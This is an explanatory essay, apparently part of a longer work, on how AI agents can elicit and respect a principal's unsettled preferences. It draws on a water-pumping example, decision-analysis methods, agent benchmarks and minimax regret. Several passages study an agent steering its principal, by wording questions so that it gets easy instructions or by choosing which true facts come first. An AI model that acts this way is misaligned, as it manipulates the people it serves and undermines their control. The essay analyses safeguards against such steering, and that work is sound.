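They point out that a preference ranks options but doesn't explain the ranking. To predict what someone would endorse in a new situation, an AI needs to understand the values behind it, such as fairness or health. They suggest modelling decisions in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values together as far as they can, and then decides. The manager might find one schedule fairer and the other cheaper, fail to weigh fairness against cost, and choose one anyway.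 An AI that records only the final choice will miss the failure at the second stage. It may then keep promoting that schedule as the better one, although the manager never ranked it above the other.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss changing preferences. If people change their minds because they learn something, an AI can aim for what they would prefer if they were better informed, and the researchers accept this as a partial solution. But people's values can also change without their becoming better informed, for example when they adopt a new way of life. In that case, there is no obvious reason to favour the later preferences over the earlier ones.

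They therefore propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, so a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. It should not assume it knows what the person values. When a choice is hard, it should accept that and help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better. It should also respect other people's values, which for the pumping agent would include the values of the people living on the hill.

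They also consider how to stop an assistant from steering people towards convenient instructions. If an assistant is rewarded for carrying out whatever instruction it currently has, and those rewards add up over time, it has an incentive to get easy instructions. The pumping agent might word its question to get the reply "pressure" because keeping the present schedule is less work.

Their remedy draws on a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for AI systems that neither seek nor resist being shut down. The assistant would rank all the outcomes that could follow from a given sequence of instructions, but would not rank outcomes from different sequences against each other. The pumping agent would then try to protect the pressure or save money, whichever the manager asked for, but would have no reason to seek one instruction over the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit it is unclear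 how to build such preferences into AI systems on a large scale.

A defender of preference satisfaction could reply that most tasks don't need any of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that in narrow contexts, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other, so a single scale can work well. Pump scheduling looks like a narrow task, but it is less like buying groceries because it involves deciding which households should put up with weak showers.

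Another reply is that developers still have to find out what people expect of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training AI systems on human judgements about this, but people may construct those judgements while answering too. If so, the wording of the questions would also affect these more general judgements. The effect might be smaller, since people probably have firmer views about whether an assistant should manipulate them than about how much water pressure is worth £30,000.

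### One manager, two replies

Suppose the cheaper plan would save £30,000. On Monday the manager tells the agent, "Keep the present schedule and protect the pressure." A week later, after a budget meeting, the manager writes, "Switch to the cheaper schedule after all." The facts have not changed, and the manager understood both plans each time. The views interpret the two replies differently:

| View | First reply | Second reply |
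|---|---|---|
| Armstrong: one-step hypotheticals | An early reaction to a new problem | A sign that the reaction depends on context |
| Chang: commitment | A new reason to protect the pressure, if the manager committed to it | A change of commitment, or more drifting, and not necessarily a mistake |
| Picking | An arbitrary choice between equally good plans | Another arbitrary choice, no worse than the first |
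| Tang and colleagues: permission | Authority to run the present schedule | Authority to run the cheaper schedule from now on |
| Bernheim: welfare | An informed judgement that deserves respect | A conflicting judgement that deserves equal respect, so neither plan is unambiguously better |
| Sugden: context-dependence | A choice that need not reflect a hidden preference | Another such choice, with no error to correct |
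| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues: a good assistant | Evidence about the manager's values | Evidence that the manager finds the choice hard |

The agent can run the cheaper schedule tonight under any of these views, but permission is the most direct reason for switching. The second reply can replace the first even if it is no wiser.

The views differ more over what the agent may do elsewhere. Suppose another hill district faces the same trade-off and nobody has asked the manager about it. The two replies could help the agent predict what the manager would say, though not very confidently. If the manager has committed to treating all districts alike, that commitment would cover this district too, but the agent can't make such a commitment for the manager. The permission covers only the first district, so the agent would need to ask again even if it could predict the answer perfectly.

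## Can better questioning help a principal form a view?

The agent could change how it asks the manager about the second hill district. If it asks "Which matters more?", the manager has to form a view without help in the few seconds before replying. Analysts who advise governments on energy, pollution and waste have developed slower methods that help people work out a view one piece at a time. AI researchers have recently begun to test whether agents can do something similar. But anyone who helps a person form a view can also influence which view they form.

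### Building a value piece by piece

Economists sometimes need a price for something that nobody sells, such as a clean lake. In *contingent valuation*, they use surveys to ask people what they would pay for it. In 1989 an American appeals court gave such answers equal standing with evidence from people's actual behaviour in calculating what polluters owe for damaging natural resources.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that these surveys are too demanding. Someone can care strongly about a lake without having any sum of money in mind, so the survey creates the sum it is meant to measure. They therefore said researchers should think of themselves as architects who build a value rather than archaeologists who dig one up.

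They cite a 1979 experiment in which people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society. One group compared each death with a standard loss of $1,000,000, and another with a loss of $10,000. A person who puts the social cost of a death from alcohol at $900,000 should answer 0.9 in the first group and 90 in the second. The groups' actual averages were 0.91 and 0.89. People agreed closely on which deaths were worse and by how much, but the sums of money their answers implied differed between the groups by a factor of 100. As with the arbitrary numbers in Ariely and colleagues' experiments, the answers were orderly relative to each other, but their general level came from the question.

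Gregory and colleagues recommend trusting people's valuations of the parts more than their overall valuations, the reverse of what many economists did at the time. When people judge something complicated as a whole, they use fewer considerations than they think they do, whereas simple sums of their judgements of the parts predict known totals well. The researchers therefore propose borrowing from *multiattribute utility theory*, which scores an option on each thing that matters and then combines the scores. Their method has four steps, which they illustrate with a pollutant dumped in Lake Michigan.

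First, the analyst finds out what matters. Experts supply the facts, for instance that many fish will die. Three to ten small groups of affected people then explain why they care. They might say that dead fish make beaches ugly, that a species loses genetic diversity, or that fishing crews lose their jobs. The analyst arranges these concerns in a tree, from broad headings such as scenic beauty down to measures such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach.

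The analyst also checks whether the importance of one item depends on another, because if it does, adding up the scores gives the wrong total. For example, the utility's manager may dislike a plan that always affects the same streets, but that matters only if there are weak nights to share out.

In the second step, people score each measure from 0 to 100 over a fixed range and say how much the ranges matter relative to each other. The analyst checks that these statements are consistent. For example, someone who says that the full range of A matters twice as much as the full range of B, and that B's range matters four times as much as C's, should agree that A's range matters eight times as much as C's.

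The third step is to multiply each score by its weight and add the products. If the total has to be in dollars, the analyst needs at least one item whose money value is known, such as a ton of fish lost to a fishery. Finally, the analyst varies the scores and weights to see which could change the result, and asks people about those again.

### The second district, worked through

Suppose the cheaper schedule would save £30,000 a year in the second district, cause ten weak nights, and raise the number of pump repairs from one to three. The agent sets ranges that cover every schedule it might propose: savings from £0 to £40,000, weak nights from 40 to none, and pump repairs from four to none.

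The manager says that avoiding all 40 weak nights is worth twice as much as saving the full £40,000, and that saving £40,000 is worth three times as much as avoiding four repairs. The agent checks that the manager also considers avoiding the weak nights six times as important as avoiding the repairs. That gives weights of 0.6 for weak nights, 0.3 for savings and 0.1 for repairs.

| Attribute | Weight | Present schedule | Cheaper schedule |
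|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 0.3 | £0: 0 points | £30,000: 75 points |
| Weak nights | 0.6 | None: 100 points | Ten: 75 points |
| Pump repairs | 0.1 | One: 75 points | Three: 25 points |
| Weighted total | | 67.5 | 70 |

The cheaper schedule scores slightly higher, although the manager gave the weak nights twice the weight of the saving, because ten nights is only a quarter of the range for weak nights and £30,000 is three quarters of the range for savings. If the agent had asked which matters more, the manager would probably have said "pressure", and the agent would have kept the present schedule.

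The weights also imply a price for each night of weak showers. If £40,000 has a weight of 0.3, then avoiding 40 weak nights is worth £80,000, or £2,000 a night. The manager can consider whether £2,000 sounds right, which is easier than producing a figure without a starting point.

A small change in the weights reverses the result. If the weight on weak nights rises above 0.625 and the weight on the saving falls by the same amount, the present schedule comes out ahead. This would happen if the manager said that pressure matters 2.3 times as much as the saving instead of twice as much. Hardly anyone could be sure of a difference that small, so the manager has learned that the plans are very close and that a better estimate of the repairs might be more useful than more thought about values.

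The agent's choice of range can also reintroduce framing. If the agent had used a range of 20 weak nights, avoiding all of them would be worth half as much as avoiding 40, so the manager should say that the nights and the saving matter equally. If the manager said "twice" again because pressure generally feels twice as important, the cheaper schedule's total would fall to 55 and the present one's would stay at 67.5. Gregory and colleagues tell analysts to choose a range that covers every reasonably possible outcome and then keep it fixed, but two careful analysts could still choose different ranges.

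They accept that their method affects the values it elicits, as every method does, and that nobody can know exactly how. They defend it by saying that it leaves a record of each step, so others can see what people did and didn't consider. When they wrote, nobody had yet used the method to price environmental damage. It requires a skilled analyst, and some people find it repugnant to put numbers on such things at all.

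In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) call for a "building code", a set of guidelines to reduce known faults in how people construct preferences. They add that the right code depends on whether the purpose is design or prediction.

In an example from Gregory and colleagues, anger at a careless chemical company may affect how much people would pay to restore a habitat. A survey meant to predict a public vote on the restoration should include that anger, since it will also affect how people vote. A survey used to set the company's bill should leave it out, because blame is legally irrelevant to the size of the damage. Similarly, an agent trying to predict what the manager would say between two meetings should ask a quick question. If it is trying to help the manager reach a policy that others can examine, it should use something closer to the table.

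### When people tried it

Public value forums brought similar methods to ordinary citizens. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* (1990) describes two of these forums, in which selected members of the West German public considered long-term energy policy. The forums combined group discussion with formal scoring and weighting, so the organisers could compare participants' intuitive preferences with those implied by their own scores.

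The two often conflicted. Participants were eager to resolve the conflicts and did so during the forum, moving towards more moderate policies. They were comfortable with the procedure, and the paper concludes that it is feasible and educational. The paper recommends the procedure mainly for small groups of opinion leaders and representatives of interested parties, because it is slow and expensive.

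This is good evidence that people without technical training can do the work, but weaker evidence that they formed views of their own. Someone who moved towards the middle may have weighed the arguments better, but may also have been trying to agree with the group. Participants could also have resolved an inconsistency badly, by changing a sound intuition to fit a model that left something out.

Some medical decision aids include a much shorter exercise, in which patients rate how strongly they feel about things such as avoiding surgery or a particular side effect. Patients' confidence afterwards is a poor measure of such an exercise, because the students in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment were surest of their preferences after easy choices, which took little effort.

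Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2019), in *Poorly Thought-Out Values*, recommend an interactive procedure for learning what someone really feels, and want the questioner to be open about helping to create the answer. But they warn that even the greatest care may fail to remove basic inconsistencies in a person's values. If an analyst keeps asking until the weights agree, the person may eventually give consistent answers only because they are tired of being asked.

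People may also refuse to make the trade-off. *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions* (Gregory, 2002) discusses research by psychologists Jonathan Baron and Philip Tetlock on values that people will not exchange for money. Some people consider one abortion as bad as a hundred, for example, and many are offended by a question that puts a price on children's health. When pressed, they may give a number that reveals nothing about what they value. Gregory advises analysts to raise the problem openly and get people's permission before using these techniques.

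He is equally critical of consultations that avoid trade-offs. Many public meetings produce long lists of concerns, but nobody helps the participants decide between them. In one set of interviews about American watershed planning, fewer than half of those involved said public participation had helped clarify the issues. An agent that answered the manager's uncertainty with a well-organised list of pros and cons would also be leaving the manager to weigh them without help.

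### Agents that explain before they ask

An analyst can spend a day with a small group, but an AI agent usually has only a few messages. Saracay and colleagues studied what an agent can do with so few. In their model, COPREF, a person can state some preferences when asked, but needs examples or an explanation before stating others.

To test this with real people, they asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each participant got the same ten questions about features such as price, neckline and shoulder style. Participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help received it and then had another chance to answer.

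Every participant asked for help at least once. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Requests for explanations were concentrated in a few technical features, such as shoulder style, but gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone. An agent therefore can't work from a fixed list of questions that need explaining.

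The percentages are weak evidence of the quality of the preferences. Saracay and colleagues counted a preference as "unlocked" if the participant wrote anything in the answer box. Someone who had just asked a researcher for help might write "the second one" out of politeness. The measure could also miss successes, because a person who learns what a raglan sleeve is and then selects "I don't care" has arguably formed a view about it. Nobody was asked again without help, so some participants who answered after getting help might have answered on a second attempt anyway. The researchers recruited by word of mouth, and most of the participants were probably under 30.

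Saracay and colleagues then built COSHOP, which tests AI shopping agents on simulated customers. Each customer is based on a real person's purchases or ratings and has one target item, either a piece of clothing, a film or a book. The agent talks with the customer for up to five turns, then searches a catalogue of at least 26,000 items and recommends five. It succeeds only if the customer then picks the target. A customer who has formed too few preferences may overlook the target even when it is on the list.

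No agent succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three catalogues, and for books the best agent succeeded only 20% of the time. The difficulty came from the conversation rather than the search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the customer's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to talk to the customer. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with customers who could answer any question and 27.7% with customers who sometimes needed examples or explanations.

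The conversations show why. The agents asked many questions and showed some examples, but none explained a technical feature without being asked. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask customers to confirm something they had already said. When customers asked for more detail about an item, agents often repeated features the customers already knew about.

As a crude remedy, the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue. GPT-4.1 mini then brought out 61% of the customer's preferences, up from 44%, and its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Real shoppers might not benefit as much, because they would probably stop reading a long description before forming a preference about every feature, as a simulated customer can.

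COSHOP can't show that explanations help people, because its designers built that assumption into the simulated customers. It does show that agents rarely offer explanations, even when instructions summarising the theory suggest doing so. Every simulated customer has a fixed target, so COSHOP tests how well agents help people discover preferences rather than construct them. The five models tested are older than today's leading ones, so current agents may score higher.

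### Preferences that a detail can trigger

The manager might also care about something that no general question would bring up. For example, the manager may have no preference about when the pumps stop until the agent mentions that pressure would be lowest at around seven in the evening. The manager may then realise that this is when families bath their children, and ask whether the pumps could run then and stop later.

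*ACCORD* (2026) calls this a *triggered preference*, which users reveal only when the agent mentions the particular detail that prompts it. The paper tests agents on 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel bookings, again with simulated users. These users also have preferences they will state if asked, preferences they are prepared to relax, and preferences that are impossible to satisfy. When a preference is impossible to satisfy, the agent has to explain this and agree on an alternative.

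Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, but it satisfied all of a user's preferences in fewer than 30% of tasks. With the standard prompt, its average scores for each kind of preference, out of 1, were:

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Stated if asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, with an acceptable alternative | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

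The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because agents get some credit even when they fail to satisfy them. *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind for every model in both settings. That is true for shopping, but in travel three of the five models did worse on impossible preferences under the standard prompt. The shopping tasks also contain only about 35 triggered preferences, so the shopping scores for that kind are imprecise.

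The researchers instructed agents to decide at each step whether they were too uncertain about the user's wishes to act, but this brought no consistent benefit. Some of the weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns, and in the travel tasks DeepSeek-V3.2 completed only 57% of its bookings instead of all of them. Telling an agent to notice uncertainty does not help much if the agent then asks questions that the user can't yet answer.

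*ACCORD* probably makes triggered preferences harder to reach than they are in real life. In one task, the traveller refuses to fly with three named airlines but says so only if the agent brings them up. A real traveller would surely say so if asked, "Are there any airlines you avoid?", but the simulated user is instructed to deflect general questions. The triggered preferences are also fixed in advance, like the targets in COSHOP, so the test measures whether the agent names the right detail, not how that detail affects a person's values.

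Both benchmarks nevertheless suggest that, before asking for a decision, the agent should tell the manager when and for whom the pressure would drop, as well as by how much. This takes only a few sentences.

### When helping becomes steering

Those few sentences also let the agent influence the result. It could mention the elderly tenant who couldn't use her shower, or the leaking main that the saving would pay to replace, and both would be true and relevant. According to query theory, what the manager thinks of first can make competing reasons harder to recall. An agent that explains more has more opportunities to choose what comes first.

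Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in 2024 how difficult it is to write a rule that stops an agent from changing people's preferences. Their framework, as described in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), treats a person's preferences as part of the situation that an AI system's actions can alter. A designer then has to decide which of the person's preferences should count. A system that learns by imitating people gives priority to the preferences they had early on. RLHF favours the judgements they make after an interaction, and many recommender systems favour what holds their attention at the time.

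Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that avoids choosing between these. Under this rule, a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Suppose the manager mildly favours pressure now but would come to favour the saving after a full explanation, and would then switch schedules. Explaining is better than staying silent by the later preferences but worse by the present ones, because the hill loses pressure, so the rule forbids the explanation. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and Kanwal and Tran think the rule would often recommend it.

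Even if the agent says nothing, the manager is still influenced, because they have to decide and will rely on last month's budget or whichever resident wrote most recently. Kanwal and Tran therefore accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences and propose to limit how they do it. Their model separates what the system does from how it presents information and options. It also tracks the person's beliefs separately from their preferences, which distinguishes correcting a mistake about hydraulics from changing someone's mind about fairness.

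They suggest five limits:

- The system should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should endorse the outcome when looking back on it.
- The system should change the person's preferences only so far and so fast.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

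The third limit is the most direct answer to the worry about steering. Let θₜ be the person's preferences at time t, and let d measure the distance between two sets of preferences. The system compares what it expects θₜ to be under its own behaviour with what it would be under some baseline:

Δ(t) = d(expected θₜ with the system, expected θₜ with the baseline).

The sum of these gaps over the whole period must stay within a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a maximum δ. Suppose the manager would give pressure a weight of 0.60 after reading a plain briefing by a colleague. If the agent's explanations are expected to raise this weight to 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66 in three successive months, the gaps are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, for a total of 0.12 counted toward B.

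Kanwal and Tran want δ to limit the speed of change, but as written, it limits the size of the gap at any moment. With δ at 0.06, an agent could move the manager the whole way in one afternoon. A limit on speed would have to compare each month's gap with the one before.

Choosing a baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran say it could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others. But when someone has no settled view, each possible baseline helps to construct a different preference. If the baseline were the colleague's briefing, and it happened to begin with the budget, an agent that began with the tenants would appear to be steering, though neither starting point is more neutral than the other.

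Each of the other limits also leaves room for steering. The agent could reduce the conflict between thrift and fairness by persuading the manager to care less about fairness. It could mention only the tenants and still obey the rule on beliefs, because everything it said would be accurate. And a manager whom the agent has steered towards pressure will probably approve of the decision later, because they will judge it by their new preferences.

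The limits are more convincing together than separately, because a system that changed the manager's values enough to win approval might exceed its budget for influence. But nobody has tested them on people. Kanwal and Tran present them as one possible set, and leave open how to measure preferences and how much influence to allow. They also suggest the requirements should grow with a system's influence. An agent that asks a utility manager one question a month needs fewer safeguards than an assistant that someone confides in daily.

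Some modest precautions for the pumping agent would also follow from the older methods. It could ask the manager which considerations matter before suggesting its own, present the case for each schedule at similar length, and keep a record of what it said and in what order. A colleague could then check whether the agent had, for example, described one tenant's bathroom in detail but summarised the budget in half a line.

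### Telling the two apart

An agent's good intentions are hard to verify, but its effects on people can be measured. The simplest check is to have the manager choose between the schedules after the agent has helped, then ask a week later what saving would make ten weak nights acceptable. If the two answers conflict, as the gamblers' choices and prices did, the manager still has no settled view, even though the agent's help led to an answer.

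Agreement alone would not show that the agent had avoided persuading people, because effective persuasion can also make them consistent. A more revealing experiment would resemble the proposed test of discovered preferences, but vary the helper instead of the starting figure. One group of managers would get an agent that starts its explanations with the tenants, and the other an agent that starts with the budget. Suppose that before any discussion of reasons, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second favour pressure. If thorough explanation helps people work out what their own values imply, the 30-point gap should shrink as the conversations continue. If it doesn't, the managers' views depend on which agent they got.

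A formed view should also change when something relevant changes. Gregory and colleagues cite a finding by Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch that people in Toronto would pay almost as much to maintain fishing in a small part of Ontario as in the whole province. Their answers hardly reflected how much fishing was at stake. The agent could ask about 20 weak nights instead of ten and see whether the manager wants a larger saving in return. It could also change something irrelevant, such as the order of the two plans, and check whether the answer stays the same.

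Later endorsement is the test most people would think of first, and it needs the most care. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments readily defended choices they had never made, so a manager who says they still agree a month later has not proved much. Someone other than the agent should ask the question, and the manager should first hear what the agent said, what it left out and what an agent with the opposite emphasis would have said. Approval after that is much stronger evidence, but it still isn't decisive, because a month of running one schedule and defending it to colleagues may also have changed the manager's preferences.

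The benchmarks can't supply these tests because their simulated users are told what to prefer, and those instructions would determine whether they passed. The tests would need real principals making decisions they cared about, over weeks. The researchers would also have to allow for people whose values don't rank the options. In COSHOP and *ACCORD*, bringing out more preferences always counts as progress. But an agent that left every manager with a firm opinion about the hill would be suspect, because some managers should still say that neither schedule is better after hearing both sides and answering in both frames.

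## What can an AI do while the principal has no settled view?

Even when a manager finds neither schedule better, the pumps have to run tonight. The agent therefore needs a way to choose without the manager's ranking, and it can start by working out how much the missing ranking matters.

### Choosing without a fixed weight

Suppose the agent has three pumping schedules for the second hill district. Plan A, the present schedule, keeps the pressure even. Plan B pumps mostly when electricity is cheap. Plan C also uses the cheap hours but protects pressure in the early evening. The agent scores each plan from 0 to 10 on even pressure and on saving. It gives even pressure a weight w between 0 and 1, and saving a weight of 1 − w.

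| Plan | Even pressure | Saving | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2 + 7w |
| B | 3 | 8 | 8 − 5w |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Plan A's value, for example, is 9w + 2(1 − w), which simplifies to 2 + 7w.

The manager can't name w, but has firmly rejected trades that would put it below 0.3 or above 0.7. The weights in between are *admissible*. An option is *necessarily optimal* if it is best under every admissible weight, and *possibly optimal* if it is best under at least one. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) defines both terms this way for a different family of preference models. If one plan were necessarily optimal, the agent would not need to know the weight. B is best up to 0.4, C from 0.4 to about 0.57, and A above that, so all three are possibly optimal and none is necessarily optimal.

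An AI can use *minimax regret* to choose a plan in this situation. A plan's *regret* at a given weight is how much less valuable it is than the best plan at that weight. The AI picks the plan whose largest regret over the admissible weights is smallest. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes the largest regret as the loss if an adversary could choose the user's utility function from those still possible.

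| Plan | Regret at w = 0.3 | Regret at w = 0.7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| B | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A plan's regret is always largest at one end of the range, so the agent only has to check the two ends. Under the rule, the agent picks C, which is never more than 0.9 points worse than the best plan.

Unlike the value-of-information formula, the calculation needs no probabilities. *UCP-Networks* (2013) considers minimax regret reasonable when nobody has probabilities to use. But researchers developed this use of it for systems that don't know a user's true utility function, and *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) distinguishes this ignorance from a person's own indecision. If the manager has no true weight, the 0.9 can't measure a loss relative to what the manager really wants. It does mean that plan C scores at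 most 0.9 points below the best plan, whichever admissible weight a critic applies. This guarantee is weaker, but useful to a manager who has to defend the schedule to both the hill and the finance committee.

### Which questions still matter

The agent can use the same figures to decide what to ask. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), a system questions the user until the largest regret is acceptably small or further questions would be too burdensome. An agent that can tolerate a regret of 1 point doesn't need to ask the manager anything more about the weight.

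To do better, the agent should ask about a weight at which the best plan changes. Moving from C to A gains three points of pressure and gives up four points of saving, which is worthwhile only if w is above about 0.57. If the manager would make that exchange, A is best at every remaining weight. If not, the agent stays with C, whose largest regret falls to 0.5.

Other questions wouldn't change the agent's plan. It has already picked C, which is best at every weight from 0.4 to 0.57, so an answer that only places w in that range makes no difference. Once the agent knows w is in that range, it shouldn't ask whether w is closer to 0.45 or 0.55. The manager might find that question very hard and answer it differently every day, but C would still be the best schedule.

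These methods have trouble with the kind of answer the manager is likely to give. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) objects that they assume perfect feedback and can't handle contradictory replies. If the manager's answer to one wording puts w above 0.57 and the answer to another puts it below 0.4, no weight fits both. The agent could widen the range until it covers both answers. That would work in this example because even if w could be anything from 0 to 1, C's largest regret would be 3, while A's and B's would each be 6.

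Minimax regret can also favour a compromise too much. If C scored only 5 on each count, then at every weight A or B would beat it, but its largest regret would be 1.9, still the smallest of the three. The rule would then pick C, which nobody with a definite weight would choose. Some people would accept this to avoid a bigger mistake. An agent that doesn't accept it can first discard any plan that isn't possibly optimal.

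Some compromises are worse than that. The agent might alternate between A and B every week, so residents never know when their showers will work and the utility has to run two sets of shifts. If that plan scored 3 on each count, it would be worth less than both A and B at every admissible weight. Minimax regret would reject it, but an agent that just looked for a middle option might not notice the problem.

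The guarantee also applies only to the plans the agent compared. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a limit on regret for one set of options doesn't generally hold for another. If a new pump allowed a plan that scored 10 on pressure and 4 on saving, C's largest regret would rise from 0.9 to 2.2. The paper therefore presents a method for learning each person's weights, which can be reused when the options change. That is a good solution for people who have such weights, but a principal with no settled view may not have them.

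### Can language models tell when to ask?

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell when missing information matters. By their rule, a model should act if at least one option is acceptable under every preference the person might have. It should ask if each possible preference can be satisfied but no single option satisfies them all. If no option meets the stated requirements, it should relax them by proposing the smallest permitted change.

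In one of their examples, four people rank four apartments, and the rule is to choose the apartment whose lowest ranking is highest. Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third. Now suppose the model is missing one of the first resident's comparisons. If the missing comparison is between apartments 1 and 3, apartment 1 wins either way, so the model should choose it. If it is between apartments 1 and 2, the answer decides which of those two wins, so the model should ask.

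In another version, the model knows all the rankings but not which rule the group uses to combine them. Two possible rules select apartment 4 and a third selects apartment 1. Li and colleagues say the model should ask which rule applies, because nothing in the task justifies choosing an apartment just because most of the possible rules select it.

The main test had 4,320 tasks about apartments, meetings, sharing out objects and matching two groups. The tasks came in pairs, with one calling for action and the other for a question or a changed requirement.

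| Model | Correct decisions | Both tasks in a pair correct | Both correct, missing-preference pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | 79.4% |

Most of the mistakes by the GPT-6 and Claude models came from not acting when they could have. 303 of Astra's 321 errors and 468 of Claude's 551 were on tasks that called for action. Gemini intervened unnecessarily in 11.3% of the tasks that called for action and failed to intervene in 5.5% of the others.

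The prompt also affected these decisions. On half of the tasks, Astra's score for complete pairs rose from 85.7% to 89.2% when the prompt specified what a reply had to contain. It reached 95.2% when the prompt also asked for evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. But the request for evidence slightly lowered Astra's accuracy on tasks with a missing preference, so the extra gain came from other tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent should always write out this comparison before it asks.

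Every task has a complete ranking of the options behind it, and a question always has an answer. In a follow-up on 540 tasks that called for a question or a changed requirement, Astra received the missing information after a valid first step and completed 99.1% of them. A manager who hasn't ranked the options can't supply that information. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the pumping agent would ask, because no plan is best at every admissible weight, but the rule provides no next step if the manager sincerely replies "I don't know". They note that minimax regret, unlike their rule, can allow a compromise with some regret. Their rule is better when the manager can answer, since the answer may lead to a plan with no regret, but the agent needs something like minimax regret to fall back on when the manager can't.

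### Acting while the question stays open

Plan C minimises the maximum regret, but the agent still needs permission to run it. It can ask, "May I run the mixed schedule until the end of March?" without asking the principal to rank the plans.

The agent could try plan B for two weeks and report on a fixed date. If gains and losses build up evenly over the year, the loss would be only about 0.09 points (2.4 ÷ 26), even under the least favourable weight. A trial can show how far the pressure falls and how residents react, but not how much weight their reaction deserves. The manager should therefore decide beforehand which results would end the trial, since otherwise the first angry letter may sway the decision.

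Trials work badly when harm does not build up evenly. If low pressure let dirty water into the pipes, one night could do more damage than a year of weak showers. Two quiet weeks in April also provide little evidence about August. And a trial that nobody reviews becomes the normal schedule without anyone choosing it. The agent can prevent this by returning to plan A on the review date unless the manager extends the trial.

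**The existing practice.** Keeping plan A has advantages. Residents have arranged their evenings around it, somebody once approved it, and the agent doesn't have to explain a change. But keeping it is still a choice, and its largest regret is 2.4, the same as plan B's. Each month on plan A uses money that could have repaired a main or lowered bills. The result may also change even if the schedule doesn't, because plan A will cost more than it did when somebody approved it if the electricity company raises its evening price. Keeping the default is easiest to defend for a short wait, or when switching back and forth would itself do harm.

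**A general principle.** The manager might find it easier to say "Pressure matters at least as much as the saving" than to say how much money avoiding a weak night is worth. Taken literally, this limits w to between 0.5 and 0.7. A's largest regret then falls to 0.5 while C's stays at 0.9, so the rule switches from C to A. But the manager probably had no such calculation in mind, and what "as much as" means depends on the ranges of pressure and money the two scales cover. A principle that rules out a result is safer. If the manager says that no street should have weak pressure two nights running, the agent can check each schedule against this without any weights. Principles help least when the manager holds two that conflict, such as thrift and equal treatment, because the agent still doesn't know how to weigh one against the other.

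If the manager picks a side, the agent can record the reply as provisional, with the date, the exact question, the plans the manager saw and the day the answer lapses. Another agent reading the record is then less likely to mistake "pressure" for a standing policy. Marking the answer as provisional achieves little if nobody asks again. When the agent asks again, it should put the question before showing the old answer, because the experiments on swapped choices suggest that many people will endorse whatever the record says. The label also doesn't change what the utility does in the meantime, and if the utility sells a standby pump because of a provisional answer, that decision is final in practice.

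The manager may be the wrong person to settle a conflict between customers on the hill and all the other customers. The agent could suggest passing the decision to the board or a customer panel, along with the three plans, the range of weights and a note of which schedule will run in the meantime. The board or panel may have no settled view either, but it may have a better claim to decide.

Waiting for an answer can delay an AI's work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. It assigns penalties for waiting, for interrupting the person and for the time they spend answering. While an agent waits, it can do work that doesn't depend on the question, so an agent with plenty of such work may do better to ask early. In 864 simulated cases, the paper's method of coordinating the agents reduced the total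 penalty by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

The agents in this model can also search old records and withdraw a question if they find the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the utility's files contain an earlier decision about pressure, and each search has a 60% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, which falls to 17% after one failure and 8% after two. Wang and colleagues assume that the person can supply the correct answer when the searches fail. In the manager's case, failed searches should also make the agent suspect that nobody ever made such a decision, and that any reply will be a new decision.

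All these options work best when the utility can reverse its decision, which it sometimes can't. Suppose a supplier offers a five-year electricity contract that makes sense only with plan B, and the offer ends on Friday. The utility has no time for a trial, and if it does nothing, it loses the offer for good. The agent could ask the supplier for another week, or for a clause that lets the utility leave after a year. If the supplier refuses, someone with authority has to decide by Friday without a settled view. The agent can tell them which choice has the smallest worst-case regret, but it should not sign the contract based on that calculation.

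### What developers tell their models

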